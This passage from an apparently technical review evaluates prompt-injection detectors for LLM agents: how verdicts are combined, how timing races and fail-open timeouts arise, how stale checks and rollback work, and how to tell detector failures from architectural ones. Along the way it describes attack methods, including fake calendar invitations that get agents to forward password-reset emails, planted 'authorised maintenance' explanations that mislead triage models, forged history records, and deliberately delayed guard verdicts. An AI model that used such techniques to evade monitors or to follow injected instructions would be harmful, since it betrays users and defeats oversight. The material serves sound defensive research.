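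Which detector raised the flag also matters. Suppose detector A catches 90% of injections and flags 10% of harmless outputs, while detector B catches 50% and flags 0.1%. The evidence favours an attack by 4.5 to 1 if only A flags an output, and by about 56 to 1 if only B does. A rule that only counts votes would treat these cases alike.

### Shared errors

Independence is the weak point of this arithmetic. Two detectors may have learned from similar training data, or an attacker may revise a text until it passes both. If each detector flags a certain kind of output with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts, then

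P(both flag) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Here ρ is 0 for independent detectors and 1 for detectors that always agree. If the two 70% detectors have ρ = 0.5 on both injected and harmless outputs, blocking when either one flags an output catches 80.5% of injections instead of 91%. Blocking only when both flag it catches 59.5%, but the false-positive rate for this rule rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. If one in 1,000 outputs contains an injection, the probability that an output flagged by both detectors contains one falls from 83% to about 11%.

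The 21-to-1 ratio for a single flag does not change, because the correlation halves the number of disagreements on both kinds of output. It would change if the detectors shared more errors on one kind than on the other. Shared errors therefore mainly weaken agreement as evidence, which an operator relies on when requiring two flags. To measure this effect, the operator has to record both detectors' verdicts on the same labelled outputs, because multiplying separately published error rates would miss it.

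### One page in three versions

Chen and colleagues gave each judge every test page in the three text formats, all of which keep the injection. The open model GPT-OSS 20B often gave conflicting verdicts on the same page. Of the attacks it caught in at least one format, it caught 18.49% in only one. It caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single format and 87.68% when a flag in any format counted. The same rule raised DeepSeek V3.1's detection rate by 9.38 percentage points.

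They calculate these gains on attacked pages only, which leaves out the false alarms the rule would add. They also report that GPT-OSS flagged 30.34% of clean pages in HTML, 14.84% in Markdown and 34.95% in the accessibility tree, so the any-version rule must flag at least 34.95% of clean pages. If the errors were independent, it would flag about 61%. The extra 14 points of detection could therefore come with almost no additional false alarms or with about 26 points more.

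GPT-OSS seems to repeat some of its errors across versions. Its accuracy figures imply that it caught about 74% of attacks in HTML, 62% in Markdown and 74% in the accessibility tree. If its errors were independent, counting a flag in any version would have caught about 97% of attacks. The measured rate was only 87.68%, so some injections are evidently hard for this model to detect in every format.

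The format also affects which attacks get through. Detection was about 14 to 16 points lower in Markdown for injections that redefined the agent's role, overrode its preferences or advertised a tool, but only about 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers cut Markdown inputs at 40,000 characters, which may explain some of the misses in that format. To know whether screening several versions is worthwhile, a tester would need to compare it with screening one version at the same false-positive rate.

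### Opposed arguments and cross-checks

A system can also have language models argue both sides before it decides whether a prompt is an attack. In *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), a "defence attorney" model argues that the prompt is harmless, a "prosecution attorney" model argues that it is an injection, and a judge reads both arguments and gives the verdict. The paper compares this design with a single judge on 5,000 attack emails from a public competition and 330 of the harmless NotInject prompts.

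| Model | Attack emails caught, single judge | Attack emails caught, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts passed, single judge | Harmless prompts passed, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

On average, CourtGuard passed 6.36 percentage points more of the harmless prompts but caught 19.53 points fewer of the attacks. Phi is the exception, though it still missed three attacks in four. On another dataset, the share of harmless prompts passed rose by 3.45 points and the share of jailbreaks caught fell by 25.36. (Recall figures elsewhere in the paper imply a fall of about 16 points on that dataset, which is smaller but in the same direction.)

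Wu and Maslowski suggest that the single judge catches more attacks because it often settles on a classification at the start, while CourtGuard's judge has to consider both possibilities. Another possible reason is that the defence attorney supplies an innocent explanation for every input, including the attacks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two reasons. It also can't show whether CourtGuard is better than a single judge with a stricter threshold for flagging attacks, which would also miss more attacks but raise fewer false alarms.

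In *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026), one analyst model assesses whether the user's request shows harmful intent, and another whether the LLM's response would enable harm. They work separately in the first round, then read each other's findings and may revise their own. A judge resolves any remaining conflict by reasoning about it instead of counting votes. Its instructions give severe, detailed harmful content priority over an innocent-looking request.

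This design wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 11.6% for a single model that reasons step by step. Attackers who knew its structure and disguised their intent succeeded in 7.3% of cases, compared with 21.9% for the single model. When they targeted the judge, they succeeded in 8.9% of cases, compared with 24.1% for the single model.

Cross-checking reduced both kinds of error, whereas CourtGuard mostly reduced one while increasing the other. Asking two separate questions may help because an attacker must then distort two different assessments. But the studies use different models and data, so their results are only loosely comparable. Thota and colleagues also assume that the attacker writes the user's request and can't see what the individual analysts conclude. The equivalent for an agent, which their experiments do not test, would use one model to look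 for planted instructions in the tool output and another to compare the proposed action with the user's request.

### An "uncertain" verdict and a vote

Lin and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to give each proposed action a risk score. It approves actions that score below 0.3 and blocks those that score 0.7 or more. A judge classifies the actions in between as safe, uncertain or unsafe. If the verdict is uncertain, a second check estimates whether the action probably came from the user's intent or from an injection. If the result is an injection, the system blocks the action and restores an earlier saved state.

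This escalation takes extra time and may add little independent evidence. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered both questions, and the second included up to 1,000 characters of context instead of 500. The same model also scored the final results. Lin and colleagues warn that LLM judges may share blind spots. If the check and the scoring made the same mistake, the reported figures would not reveal it.

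The whole system reduced the reported attack success rate (ASR) from 43.5% to 25.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode, with poisoned tool outputs and the simplest agent design. This is weak evidence that it catches injections, because the reported ASR matches the share of all attacked tasks in which the agent did something unsafe, whatever the cause. Without protection, the agent acted unsafely in 47.7% of the clean tasks where it reached a decision and in 44.6% of the poisoned ones, so the injections did not make it less safe overall. Many of the tasks are dangerous in themselves, such as a request to delete a system directory. The system also blocked 174 actions over 200 clean tasks, compared with 165 when outputs were poisoned. Some of the blocks on clean tasks were probably correct, so the count doesn't give a false-positive rate. The test compares whole systems and does not isolate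 the effect of the "uncertain" verdict.

GitHub Next instead has three models vote, each limited to "harmful" or "harmless", and two matching votes decide. If one model returns nothing, or something the system can't interpret, and the other two don't agree, the system blocks the input. Three valid votes always produce a majority, so disagreement alone never triggers this fail-closed rule.

If three independent detectors each catch 70% of injections and wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs, as above, then requiring at least two to flag an output would catch 78% of injections and flag 0.03% of harmless outputs. Both rates are better than a single detector's, but shared errors would reduce the gain. GitHub Next chose models from three different developers for this reason and lists tracking shared failures as future work.

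The test covered 590 inputs, half of them harmful, drawn from software updates and agent conversations. The best group of three cheaper models, which voted on each input, missed four harmful inputs and flagged no harmless ones. A single, more expensive model missed three and also flagged no harmless ones. A difference of one miss is too small to rank the two designs. The results table omits the three voting models' individual scores, so readers can't tell how much voting improved on the group's best model. With only 295 harmless inputs, the true false-positive rate of either design could be as high as about 1%. The group processed about two thirds more text than the single model because all three of its models read every input.

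### A language model that weighs several signals

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) studied how a language model handles several security signals at once. He simulated the network of a large cloud company, where detectors watch logins, devices and running programs. The signals come from security logs rather than an LLM agent's tools, but the problem is similar because some fields contain text the attacker wrote and others contain records the attacker can't change.

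Before the language model sees anything, a formula combines the signals about each person, device or service. A new signal with weight w raises the existing risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

This is called noisy-OR, a graded version of blocking an output when either detector flags it. It has no term for a detector that doesn't flag the output, so a pass never lowers the risk. The risk falls only with time. Each signal's weight is w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is its score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day. With a score of 0.8, a rule that fires once a day gets a weight of 0.73, and a rule that fires 90 times a day gets 0.08.

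The rule for combining scores made a large difference to how many attacks were found. When Canale allowed ten false positives a day, adding up the scores found 2% of attacks and noisy-OR found 10%. Noisy-OR with the strong weighting for rare signals found 49%.

A language model then decided which of the combined alerts a human analyst should see. In a two-day simulation, the models reduced false positives from 32.7 a day to about three. However, of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 (44%) and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%), which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. Every event the models cited was in the material they had received. Trusted tables that link people, devices and services helped them interpret that material. Without the tables, the share of all attacks that remained visible with Flash-Lite fell from 30%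 to 21%, with no change in false positives.

Canale also tested whether attackers could mislead the models by writing text in the fields they control. Plausible explanations, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, worked much better than plain commands to classify the activity as harmless, which almost never worked. To test the explanations, an automated attacker wrote one, saw only the model's verdict and tried again. Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of 46 cases without any such text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 had already closed 4 of 28 cases. The attacker got it to close 17% of the rest on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that figure.

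The models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data, but this offers little protection against a false explanation, which contains no command for the model to ignore. Claims of authorisation are often true in ordinary work, so a model that rejected them all would raise many false alarms. Checking each claim against the organisation's own approval records would address the problem more directly.

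A fixed policy limited the damage by letting the model close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the combined risk was below 0.9. This reduced Flash-Lite's lost attacks from 17 to 11 and the attacker's success within eight attempts from 56% to 30%. Canale then built a complete system that combined the signals better and sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those detections depended on the model's verdict. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but it lost none of the 25 because each attack had raised another alert elsewhere. An attacker who planted explanations failed to hide any of the seven attacks in that test, since some alerts came from records the attacker couldn't edit. In three new simulations, however, the model lost four attacks.

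## Delayed signals: verdicts that arrive after the agent has acted

Sending a disputed output to a second detector or a person takes time, and the agent may act before the answer comes back. If a detector flags a fake calendar invitation a minute after the agent has forwarded a password-reset email to the attacker, the correct verdict comes too late to prevent the leak.

Delay can keep a correct verdict from protecting the agent in four ways. The detector may be slow, so the system must either wait or proceed without the verdict. The system may run the scan in the background without pausing the agent. An injection may stay in the agent's context for many steps before the agent acts on it. Or someone may change the data after the detector has checked them, so that the verdict no longer describes what the agent is using.

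### The race between verdict and action

Suppose the harness gives the agent the calendar listing and starts a background scan of it at the same time. The agent searches the mailbox for password reset emails, opens the newest one and forwards it. The first two steps change nothing outside the system, so the verdict is in time if it arrives before the agent forwards the email.

Let V be the time from the moment the agent receives the output until the verdict, and A the time from the same moment until the first irreversible action that the injection causes. Among attacks that would succeed without a detector,

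share prevented ≤ TPR × P(V < A)

where P(V < A) is the chance, for a flagged injection, that the verdict comes first. If a detector catches 90% of these injections and 60% of its verdicts on them arrive in time, it prevents at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the attacks. Of every 100, it misses 10 and catches 36 too late. A detector that missed nothing but ran at the same speed would prevent at most 60. The original detector with every verdict in time could prevent 90, so this operator should work on speed first.

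The figure is an upper limit because the harness also has to receive the verdict and stop the agent. An alert that waits ten minutes in a reviewer's inbox comes too late, even if the detector was fast. The figure also holds only if the 60% was measured over flagged injections. If the tester measured it over all injected outputs, the share that the detector flags in time could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

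For a monitor that only records completed actions, V is always longer than A and the limit is zero. *Faramesh* (2026) makes the same objection to after-the-fact monitoring and proposes authorising each action at the point of execution. Records of completed actions can still help an operator stop later attacks or repair damage.

How often a background scan finishes before the agent acts depends on the speed of both the scan and the agent. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two linked tool calls in a simulated team chat with GPT-4o as the agent. A small text classifier such as PromptGuard 2 would usually finish within that time, but detectors that reason in words may not. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guards for simulated robots over whole harmless episodes. Fixed rules took almost no time, guards that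 make one model call per check took 0.12–0.60 seconds, and a guard that reasons about every action took 22.81 seconds.

### When no verdict arrives in time

A system can make the agent wait for the detector's verdict before acting, but it then needs a rule for when the verdict never arrives. It can fail open, which lets the action proceed, or fail closed, which stops it.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a platform for building company agents, lets customers connect an outside threat detector (Visual Studio Magazine, *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents*, September 2025). Before each tool call, the agent sends the detector the conversation, earlier tool outputs and the proposed arguments, and the detector replies with "allow" or "block". If the detector doesn't reply within one second, the agent "assumes approval and continues", according to Microsoft's announcement.

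Microsoft's current developer documentation keeps this rule. If the detector takes 1,000 milliseconds or more to reply, the agent invokes the tool as if the detector had allowed it. The administrator documentation is less clear. It describes a setting for late replies and errors that lets the agent respond by default but can be changed to block the query. But according to a note further down the same page, the agent goes ahead if it has no decision after one second. An administrator who chooses to block should therefore test the setting, for example by connecting a dummy detector that replies after two seconds.

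Checking every tool call gives the detector more than one chance to stop an attack. In an example from Microsoft, an attacker emails a company's invoice agent with hidden instructions to search its internal documents and send back the results. Microsoft Defender blocks the search before it runs. If that verdict came late and the system failed open, the agent would read documents it didn't need, but a timely verdict on the outgoing email could still prevent the leak.

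Other developers chose to fail closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) looks for confidential data in the prompts a coding agent sends to its model. It blocks a prompt if its classifier returns an error, gives an answer the software can't interpret, or exceeds a time limit, which is ten seconds by default. The justification is that a leak can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

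*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits how long it waits for a user's approval. The system drafts rules for a task from the user's request and has the user confirm them before the agent touches any outside material. It then checks each tool call against the rules. If a call matches neither the permitted nor the forbidden patterns, the agent pauses and asks the user, and the system blocks the call if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. If the agent ran overnight with no user available, the system would therefore block every such call. In their security tests, Zhao and colleagues automatically denied all approval requests, so the results show how the system behaves at its strictest but not how long real users would take to answer.

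The downside of each policy depends on why verdicts are late. The invented figures below are for a detector with a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR. In the two right-hand columns, 2% of its verdicts fail to arrive in time.

| | All verdicts in time | 2% late, fail open | 2% late, fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs stopped | 90% | 88.2% | 90.2% |
| Harmless outputs stopped | 1% | 0.98% | 2.98% |
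| Harmless 20-output tasks blocked | 18% | 18% | 45% |
| Injected outputs stopped if the attacker delays every verdict on them | – | 0% | 100% |

If the delays are random, failing open lowers detection by less than two points, while failing closed more than doubles the number of blocked tasks. This is a fair argument for failing open when the detector is merely unreliable. The 45% figure assumes that delays occur independently. A real outage would affect many outputs at once, so it would block nearly all tasks while it lasted but fewer over a month.

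The argument doesn't hold if the attacker can cause the delay. According to *From Shield to Target* (2026), planted content can slow a guard that reasons about what it reads, so a system that fails open loses its protection. The operator of such a system should at least log every missing verdict and check for clusters around particular senders or sites.

Systems can also fail open by accident, through the code that interprets the detector's reply. In the tests for *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), the harness blocks an action if the reply from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, contains the word "unsafe" and allows it otherwise, so an empty or garbled reply would count as approval. *LEANGUARD* (2026) instead denies any call whose effect it can't determine, such as a general shell command or a market order without a price.

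Stopping isn't always safe, however. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) presents a control layer for robots that fails closed, but acknowledges that this could cause failures during urgent operations. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) limits the problem by authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping movement or calling for help. All other actions fail closed, including when the checking program crashes. An office agent could similarly be authorised in advance to save drafts, since doing so is harmless.

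### Screening while the agent chooses its next action

A system can hold actions back without adding much delay if it screens each output while the agent's model is still working. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for browser agents. The agent's model and a smaller guard model receive each page at the same time. While the agent's model picks the next action, the guard checks the page for an injection, and the harness holds the action until the guard clears the page. If the guard flags the page, the user can approve the action or end the task.

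The two versions of the guard took 2.15 and 3.24 seconds on average, while the agents took between 5.43 and 7.74 seconds to choose an action, so the guard usually finishes first and the user notices no wait. These are averages, so some pages will still cause a delay, and a faster agent model would reduce the margin. A late verdict here only delays the agent, but the same guard connected to Copilot Studio would usually miss the one-second deadline, and under the default policy its late verdicts would have no effect.

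The guard cut the success rate of static attacks on one browser agent from over 84% to at most 1.8%. It also lowered the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, particularly on shopping sites, where tasks involve longer chains of dependent steps. Agents recovered part of the loss when the user could confirm a falsely flagged page once.

Holding the action doesn't help if the guard checks the wrong content. At each step, it examines only the current page and the user's request. If it misses an injection on one page and the agent follows that injection three pages later, the guard will detect nothing wrong with the current page and approve the action.

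### Injections that take effect later

A long gap between reading a tool output and acting on it gives a slow detector more time, but it makes the connection between the two harder to find. The text classifier in the DriftNet study missed most attacks of this kind. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker can also build up an unsafe command over several steps, or have the agent change its own configuration so that the influence lasts into future sessions. The output that started the attack may then no longer be in the agent's context when the harm occurs.

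One response is to apply rules to the agent's whole history of tool calls. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by replaying recorded sessions through a program that checks such rules. They began with five general ones, each of which demands an earlier approval for a risky kind of action. The rule for deletions, for instance, flags an action a when

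destructive(a) and no earlier approved(a)

The other four cover disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. On AgentDojo sessions with GPT-4o, at least one rule flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless sessions. The rules flag harmless sessions mainly because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so nobody can approve the agent's actions. The rules therefore flag every risky kind of action, including those the user asked for.

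The table shows when the warnings came in the replay for AgentDojo's successful attacks and for STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one.

| Earliest flag | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| Only at the harmful call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| Never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

A system that holds every call until the rules have run could stop up to 70.1% of the AgentDojo attacks and a similar share of those in STAC. If the rules ran in the background and their verdicts took effect only after the current call, those limits would drop to 52.4% for AgentDojo and 11.8% for STAC. The early AgentDojo warnings came a median of only one call ahead. Some may have been coincidental, because a rule that flags every payment or email can fire on a legitimate step in the user's task before the attack begins. Kekatos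 and colleagues worked from recordings, so they couldn't observe how an agent would respond to a block.

Rules that use details from the history are more precise. Suppose an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends a payment. The same three calls could pay a regular supplier or an attacker whose account number appears only in an email. A rule that flags payments to accounts with no previous transactions can distinguish these cases. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, using this rule instead of the general rule on payments reduced the share of harmless sessions flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%.

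An attacker can exploit such a rule by writing into the history it relies on. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a transaction record, the attacker's account passed as familiar in 94% of the banking sessions that the rule had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent itself had made. The new rule defeated the planted line every time without changing detection or false alarms, but it would not stop an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

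Rules over the history can also include time limits. One example allows the agent to export data only within 24 hours of consent, so an export 12 hours after consent passes and one 48 hours after fails. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to demonstrate this, because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records the time of each call. We therefore have no measurements of how often such rules would catch a real attack or block legitimate work.

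### Checks that go out of date

A verdict on a tool output can become outdated if the data change before the agent uses them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a detector might approve a shared calendar event at noon, and an outsider might then edit the description before the agent fetches the event again. The verdict was correct for the original description but doesn't cover the edited one.

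Browser agents are especially exposed because a web page can change while the model is still deciding what to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that this decision can take several seconds and that the browser offers no way to check a page and act on it in a single step. There is little research on the problem, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers in this category.

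Lilienthal and Hong took the 66 AgentDojo tasks that involve at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 contained a step where the agent relies on something it checked earlier. They tried three remedies. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second remedy was a monitor that looked for pairs of tool calls GPT-4o had identified as risky from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. The third remedy fused two calls into one operation, which removed the time the model spent reasoning between them.

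With all three in place, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap between check and use fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, because the fall from 12% to 8% is a difference of about three tasks out of 66, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why so few executed runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the plans did. Fusing calls also removes the pause in which a detector could have screened the first tool's output.

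A more direct remedy is to repeat the check when the agent acts. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this for sixteen operations on company infrastructure. In one, an agent has read that a copy of some data passed validation and is about to put it into use when the record changes from version 17 to version 18. The action is still safe if someone only added an audit note, but not if the copy has since failed validation.

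The researchers tested the checks on a real database, with harmless changes and with changes that made the action unsafe. Refusing to write if the version had changed prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. Checking the safety condition itself, in this case whether validation still stood, prevented the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the safe actions. However, this check covered only the conditions on its list, and it missed all five hazards that the researchers had left off.

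The check and the write also have to be a single operation. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and the testers timed the change to fall between the two steps, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. Letting the model state which version it had read was also unsafe. Some models often gave the wrong number, which let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the surrounding software kept the record.

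These tests involved no injections, and their best method doesn't transfer directly to threat detectors. A database can confirm within a fraction of a millisecond that a field still contains "passed", but it can't run a language model in the middle of a write. An operator can instead tie each verdict to the exact text the detector examined. The agent then works from that copy, or the system screens the text again if it has changed. As with the version check, some of these repeat scans will be unnecessary.

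### Undoing what the agent has done

A late verdict is still useful if the system can reverse the action, for example through rollback, which restores a saved earlier state. If an injection made the agent overwrite a file or delete a calendar event, rollback can repair the damage completely if the operator keeps old versions and nobody has relied on the altered version in the meantime.

Let p be the chance that the verdict on a flagged injection comes first, and r the share of late-flagged actions that the system can fully undo. Then

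share prevented or undone ≤ TPR × (p + (1 − p) · r)

With a 90% TPR, p = 60% and r = 50%, the limit rises from 54% to 72%. Even if every action were reversible, the limit would be 90%, because the system has no prompt to undo attacks that the detector missed. An operator also shouldn't estimate r from the agent's ordinary work. Most of an office agent's actions may be easy to reverse, but r is zero for an attack that steals a password-reset email or a set of customer records. Kekatos and colleagues found that none of the three attack benchmarks records which actions are reversible, so r is hard to estimate from them.

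The system can't undo a sent email or a physical movement, or take back information that an outsider has read. A second action, which engineers call compensation, can sometimes limit the damage. For example, the operator can cancel a leaked key, reset a password or ask the bank to return a payment. Compensation works better when someone has prepared it in advance. Even then, cancelling a key doesn't undo what the attacker did while it was valid.

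Besides restoring the data, the system has to return the agent's context to a point before the agent read the poisoned output, and remove any notes or settings the agent saved afterwards. If the injection is still in the context, the agent may do the same thing again.

Before undoing or repeating an action, the system must determine whether it took place. Zheng and colleagues point out that a database can complete a write even though its confirmation arrives too late. If the harness treats the missing confirmation as a failure and retries, it may pay the same bill twice. A common safeguard is to give each action a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, so that the receiving system can detect and ignore a repeated request.

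## Telling detector weakness from architectural weakness

An operator cannot tell from an attack success rate what to repair. Suppose an agent behind a detector reads the fake calendar invitation and forwards the password-reset email. If the detector let the invitation through, a more accurate detector might have prevented the leak. If the detector flagged the invitation but the harness ignored the flag, a more accurate detector would not have helped.

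### What a correct verdict would have changed

A failure comes from a detector weakness if a correct verdict, given at the same place and time, would have prevented it. If the failure would have happened anyway because of how the system obtains, times or uses verdicts, the weakness is architectural. To tell which it is, a tester corrects the verdict, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether the harm still occurs.

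"The same place" means that the correct verdict concerns the input the detector received, at the point in the agent loop where it ran. "The same time" means that the verdict arrives when the original one did. If the detector takes three seconds and the agent forwards the email after two, even a correct verdict would arrive too late to stop the leak. That failure is architectural, although a faster detector would also fix it. The definitions show whether more accurate verdicts would help, but not always which component made the mistake.

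One replay is rarely enough to classify a breach, because an agent may follow an injection on one run and ignore it on the next. An operator who has saved the agent's state from just before the detector's verdict can restart it 20 times with the original verdict and 20 times with the correct one. If the email leaks in 12 runs with the original verdict and in none with the correct one, the weakness is in the detector. If it leaks in 12 runs with the original verdict and 11 with the correct one, the weakness is in the architecture. If it leaks in only one run with the original verdict and in none with the correct one, the operator needs many more runs to tell whether correcting the verdict prevents the leak.

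### Replacing the detector

A tester can make the same substitution across a whole benchmark, changing only the detector and keeping the agent's model, prompts, tasks, tools and permissions fixed.

| In the detector's place | Verdicts | What the runs measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | How often the unprotected agent follows injections and completes tasks |
| The real detector | Its own | The system as deployed |
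| An oracle detector | Always correct | The harm that better verdicts can't remove |
| Stand-in with false positives | Correct, but flags a set share of harmless outputs | What false alarms cost the user |
| Stand-in with misses | Correct, but passes a set share of injected outputs | How fast harm rises with the miss rate |
| Two stand-ins | Disagree on a set share of outputs | How well the rule for combining verdicts works |
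| Stand-in with a delay | Correct, but late by a set time | Whether actions wait for verdicts |

For each configuration, the tester records the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without attacks. An oracle detector never raises a flag on harmless tasks, so the agent should complete as many of them as it does with no detector. Any shortfall comes from the screening process itself, for example from timeouts.

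This procedure rests on reasoning rather than a published experiment. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that Help Net Security reported on, comes close. It compares the same agents on the same tasks with no defence and with each of several detectors, but it doesn't include an oracle.

The tester can build an oracle because they planted the injections. But with a live agent, they can't label every output in advance, since the outputs depend on what the agent does. One solution extends Liu's method of replaying calls with and without the attack. The harness applies each tool call to two copies of the environment, one attacked and one clean, and the oracle flags an output if the copies return different text. This method misses planted text that the agent has copied into a note. The harness writes the note to both copies, so they return the same text when the agent reads it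 back, and the oracle doesn't flag it. The tester therefore also has to track planted text that the agent has saved.

The oracle should take as long to return each verdict as the real detector took on that output. An instant oracle would remove the detector's delay as well as its errors, and the tester would attribute the gains from both to accuracy. A flag from the oracle should also trigger the system's usual response. If the system normally drops a flagged output, an oracle that cuts out only the planted sentence would change the system being tested.

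A stand-in detector should return the same result, right or wrong, each time it checks the same text, as a real text classifier does. Otherwise an attacker could get past it by resending the same invitation.

### A worked attribution

In a hypothetical system, each of 1,000 runs contains one injection. The detector misses 20% of injections. The harness fails to enforce 10% of flags, perhaps because one tool passes its results directly to the agent. The agent follows half of the injections that reach it.

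| Configuration | Injections that reach the agent | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Real detector, 10% of flags not enforced | 280 | 140 | 14% |
| Oracle, 10% of flags not enforced | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Real detector, every flag enforced | 200 | 100 | 10% |
| Oracle, every flag enforced | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The 280 in the second row are the 200 injections that the detector misses plus 80 of the 800 that it flags. If m is the miss rate, u the share of flags not enforced and f the share of injections the agent follows, then

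ASR = f · (m + (1 − m) · u)

The detector's share of the 14% depends on which repair the tester makes first. Replacing the detector with an oracle removes nine percentage points, and enforcing every flag then removes the other five. If the tester enforces every flag first, that removes four points and the oracle removes the other ten. The detector accounts for 64% of the harm in the first case and 71% in the second.

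The difference comes from ten successful attacks in which the detector missed the injection and the harness would have ignored a flag anyway. Fixing only the detector or only the harness would not have prevented them. By the definitions above they are architectural, since a correct verdict would not have helped. The 140 successes therefore divide into 90 detector weaknesses and 50 architectural ones. Someone who read only the logs would count 100 attacks that the detector missed and 40 that it flagged, and would overestimate how many a better detector could have prevented.

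Averaging over the two orders attributes 9.5 points to the detector and 4.5 to enforcement. This average, called the Shapley value, is a fair way to divide the total, but an operator choosing a repair should compare the results of realistic options, and a perfect detector is not available. A detector that missed 10% of injections instead of 20% would lower the ASR to 9.5%, about the same as enforcing every flag with the existing detector, and the enforcement problem may be a small software fault.

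The formula assumes that the harness would ignore flags on missed injections as often as it ignores flags on the injections the detector catches. If half of the missed injections instead arrived through the tool whose flags have no effect, the deployed system would still have an ASR of 14%, and full enforcement would still lower it to 10%. But with an oracle, 180 injections would reach the agent and 90 would succeed, for an ASR of 9% instead of the formula's 5%. The deployed system's logs could look the same in both cases, so the tester has to run the oracle and not just calculate its effect.

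Comparing the real detector with a stand-in that has the same miss rate also shows whether the real detector's misses are unusually harmful, which can't be determined from the miss rate alone. In the original example, a stand-in that misses a random 20% of injections also produces an ASR of 14%. If the real detector's ASR were 18%, its misses would be unusually harmful. Ignored flags would still account for 40 of the 180 successes, so the agent must have followed 140 of the 200 missed injections, or 70%.

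Measuring a small overlap takes many runs. With 1,000 independent runs in each configuration, the 95% margin of error on the one-point overlap is about three points. Narrowing that margin to one point would take about 10,000 runs per configuration, though using the same tasks and injections in every configuration should reduce that number.

### Why each configuration needs its own attack

The example so far uses the same injections in every row, which is reasonable only for a static attack. An adaptive attacker can't get past an oracle by rewording injections, so they will look for a weakness elsewhere. If they discover the tool whose flags have no effect and send every injection through it, all 1,000 reach the agent and 500 succeed. The same fault then results in an ASR of 50%, up from 5% under the static attack.

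Reusing attacks from the deployed system would hide this. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive test of BrowseSafe-Guard, the ASR was 84.18%, and the detector had blocked the page in only 14 of the 862 successful attacks. Counting only those 14 gives an estimated ASR of about 1.4% with an oracle, which may be too low. The program revised its injections against a detector it could evade and stopped at its first success, so it may have missed ways for a blocked page to serve the attacker's goal in some of the other 848 tasks.

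A tester who reuses attacks developed against an unprotected agent on a protected one makes the opposite error. Those attacks were not developed to evade the detector, so the results overstate how well it works.

For a fair comparison, the tester should therefore restart the search in every configuration, with the same number of attempts and the same kind of feedback. The oracle can still label each new version because the test program keeps track of what it inserts. The tester should report both the static results, which show how the configurations respond to identical inputs, and the adaptive results, which show how well each configuration withstands an attacker who learns how it works.

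### Cut-off text, wrong labels and missing context

Some failures are hard to classify because the detector did not receive everything it needed. The detectors in Liu's study accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens. Suppose the harness sends a detector only the first 512 tokens of a busy week's calendar, and the fake invitation is the last event. The detector correctly labels the text it receives as harmless, but the agent then reads the full listing and obeys the invitation. This weakness is architectural because the harness let the agent read text that the detector never received.

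This answer depends on whether the oracle checks the shortened text, which it passes, or the full listing, which it flags. Running both versions of the oracle shows how much harm truncation causes, which is the difference between their ASRs. The tester also has to decide where the detector begins. If a vendor's software accepts the full listing and shortens it internally, the software received the injection, so the operator can reasonably count the miss as the detector's.

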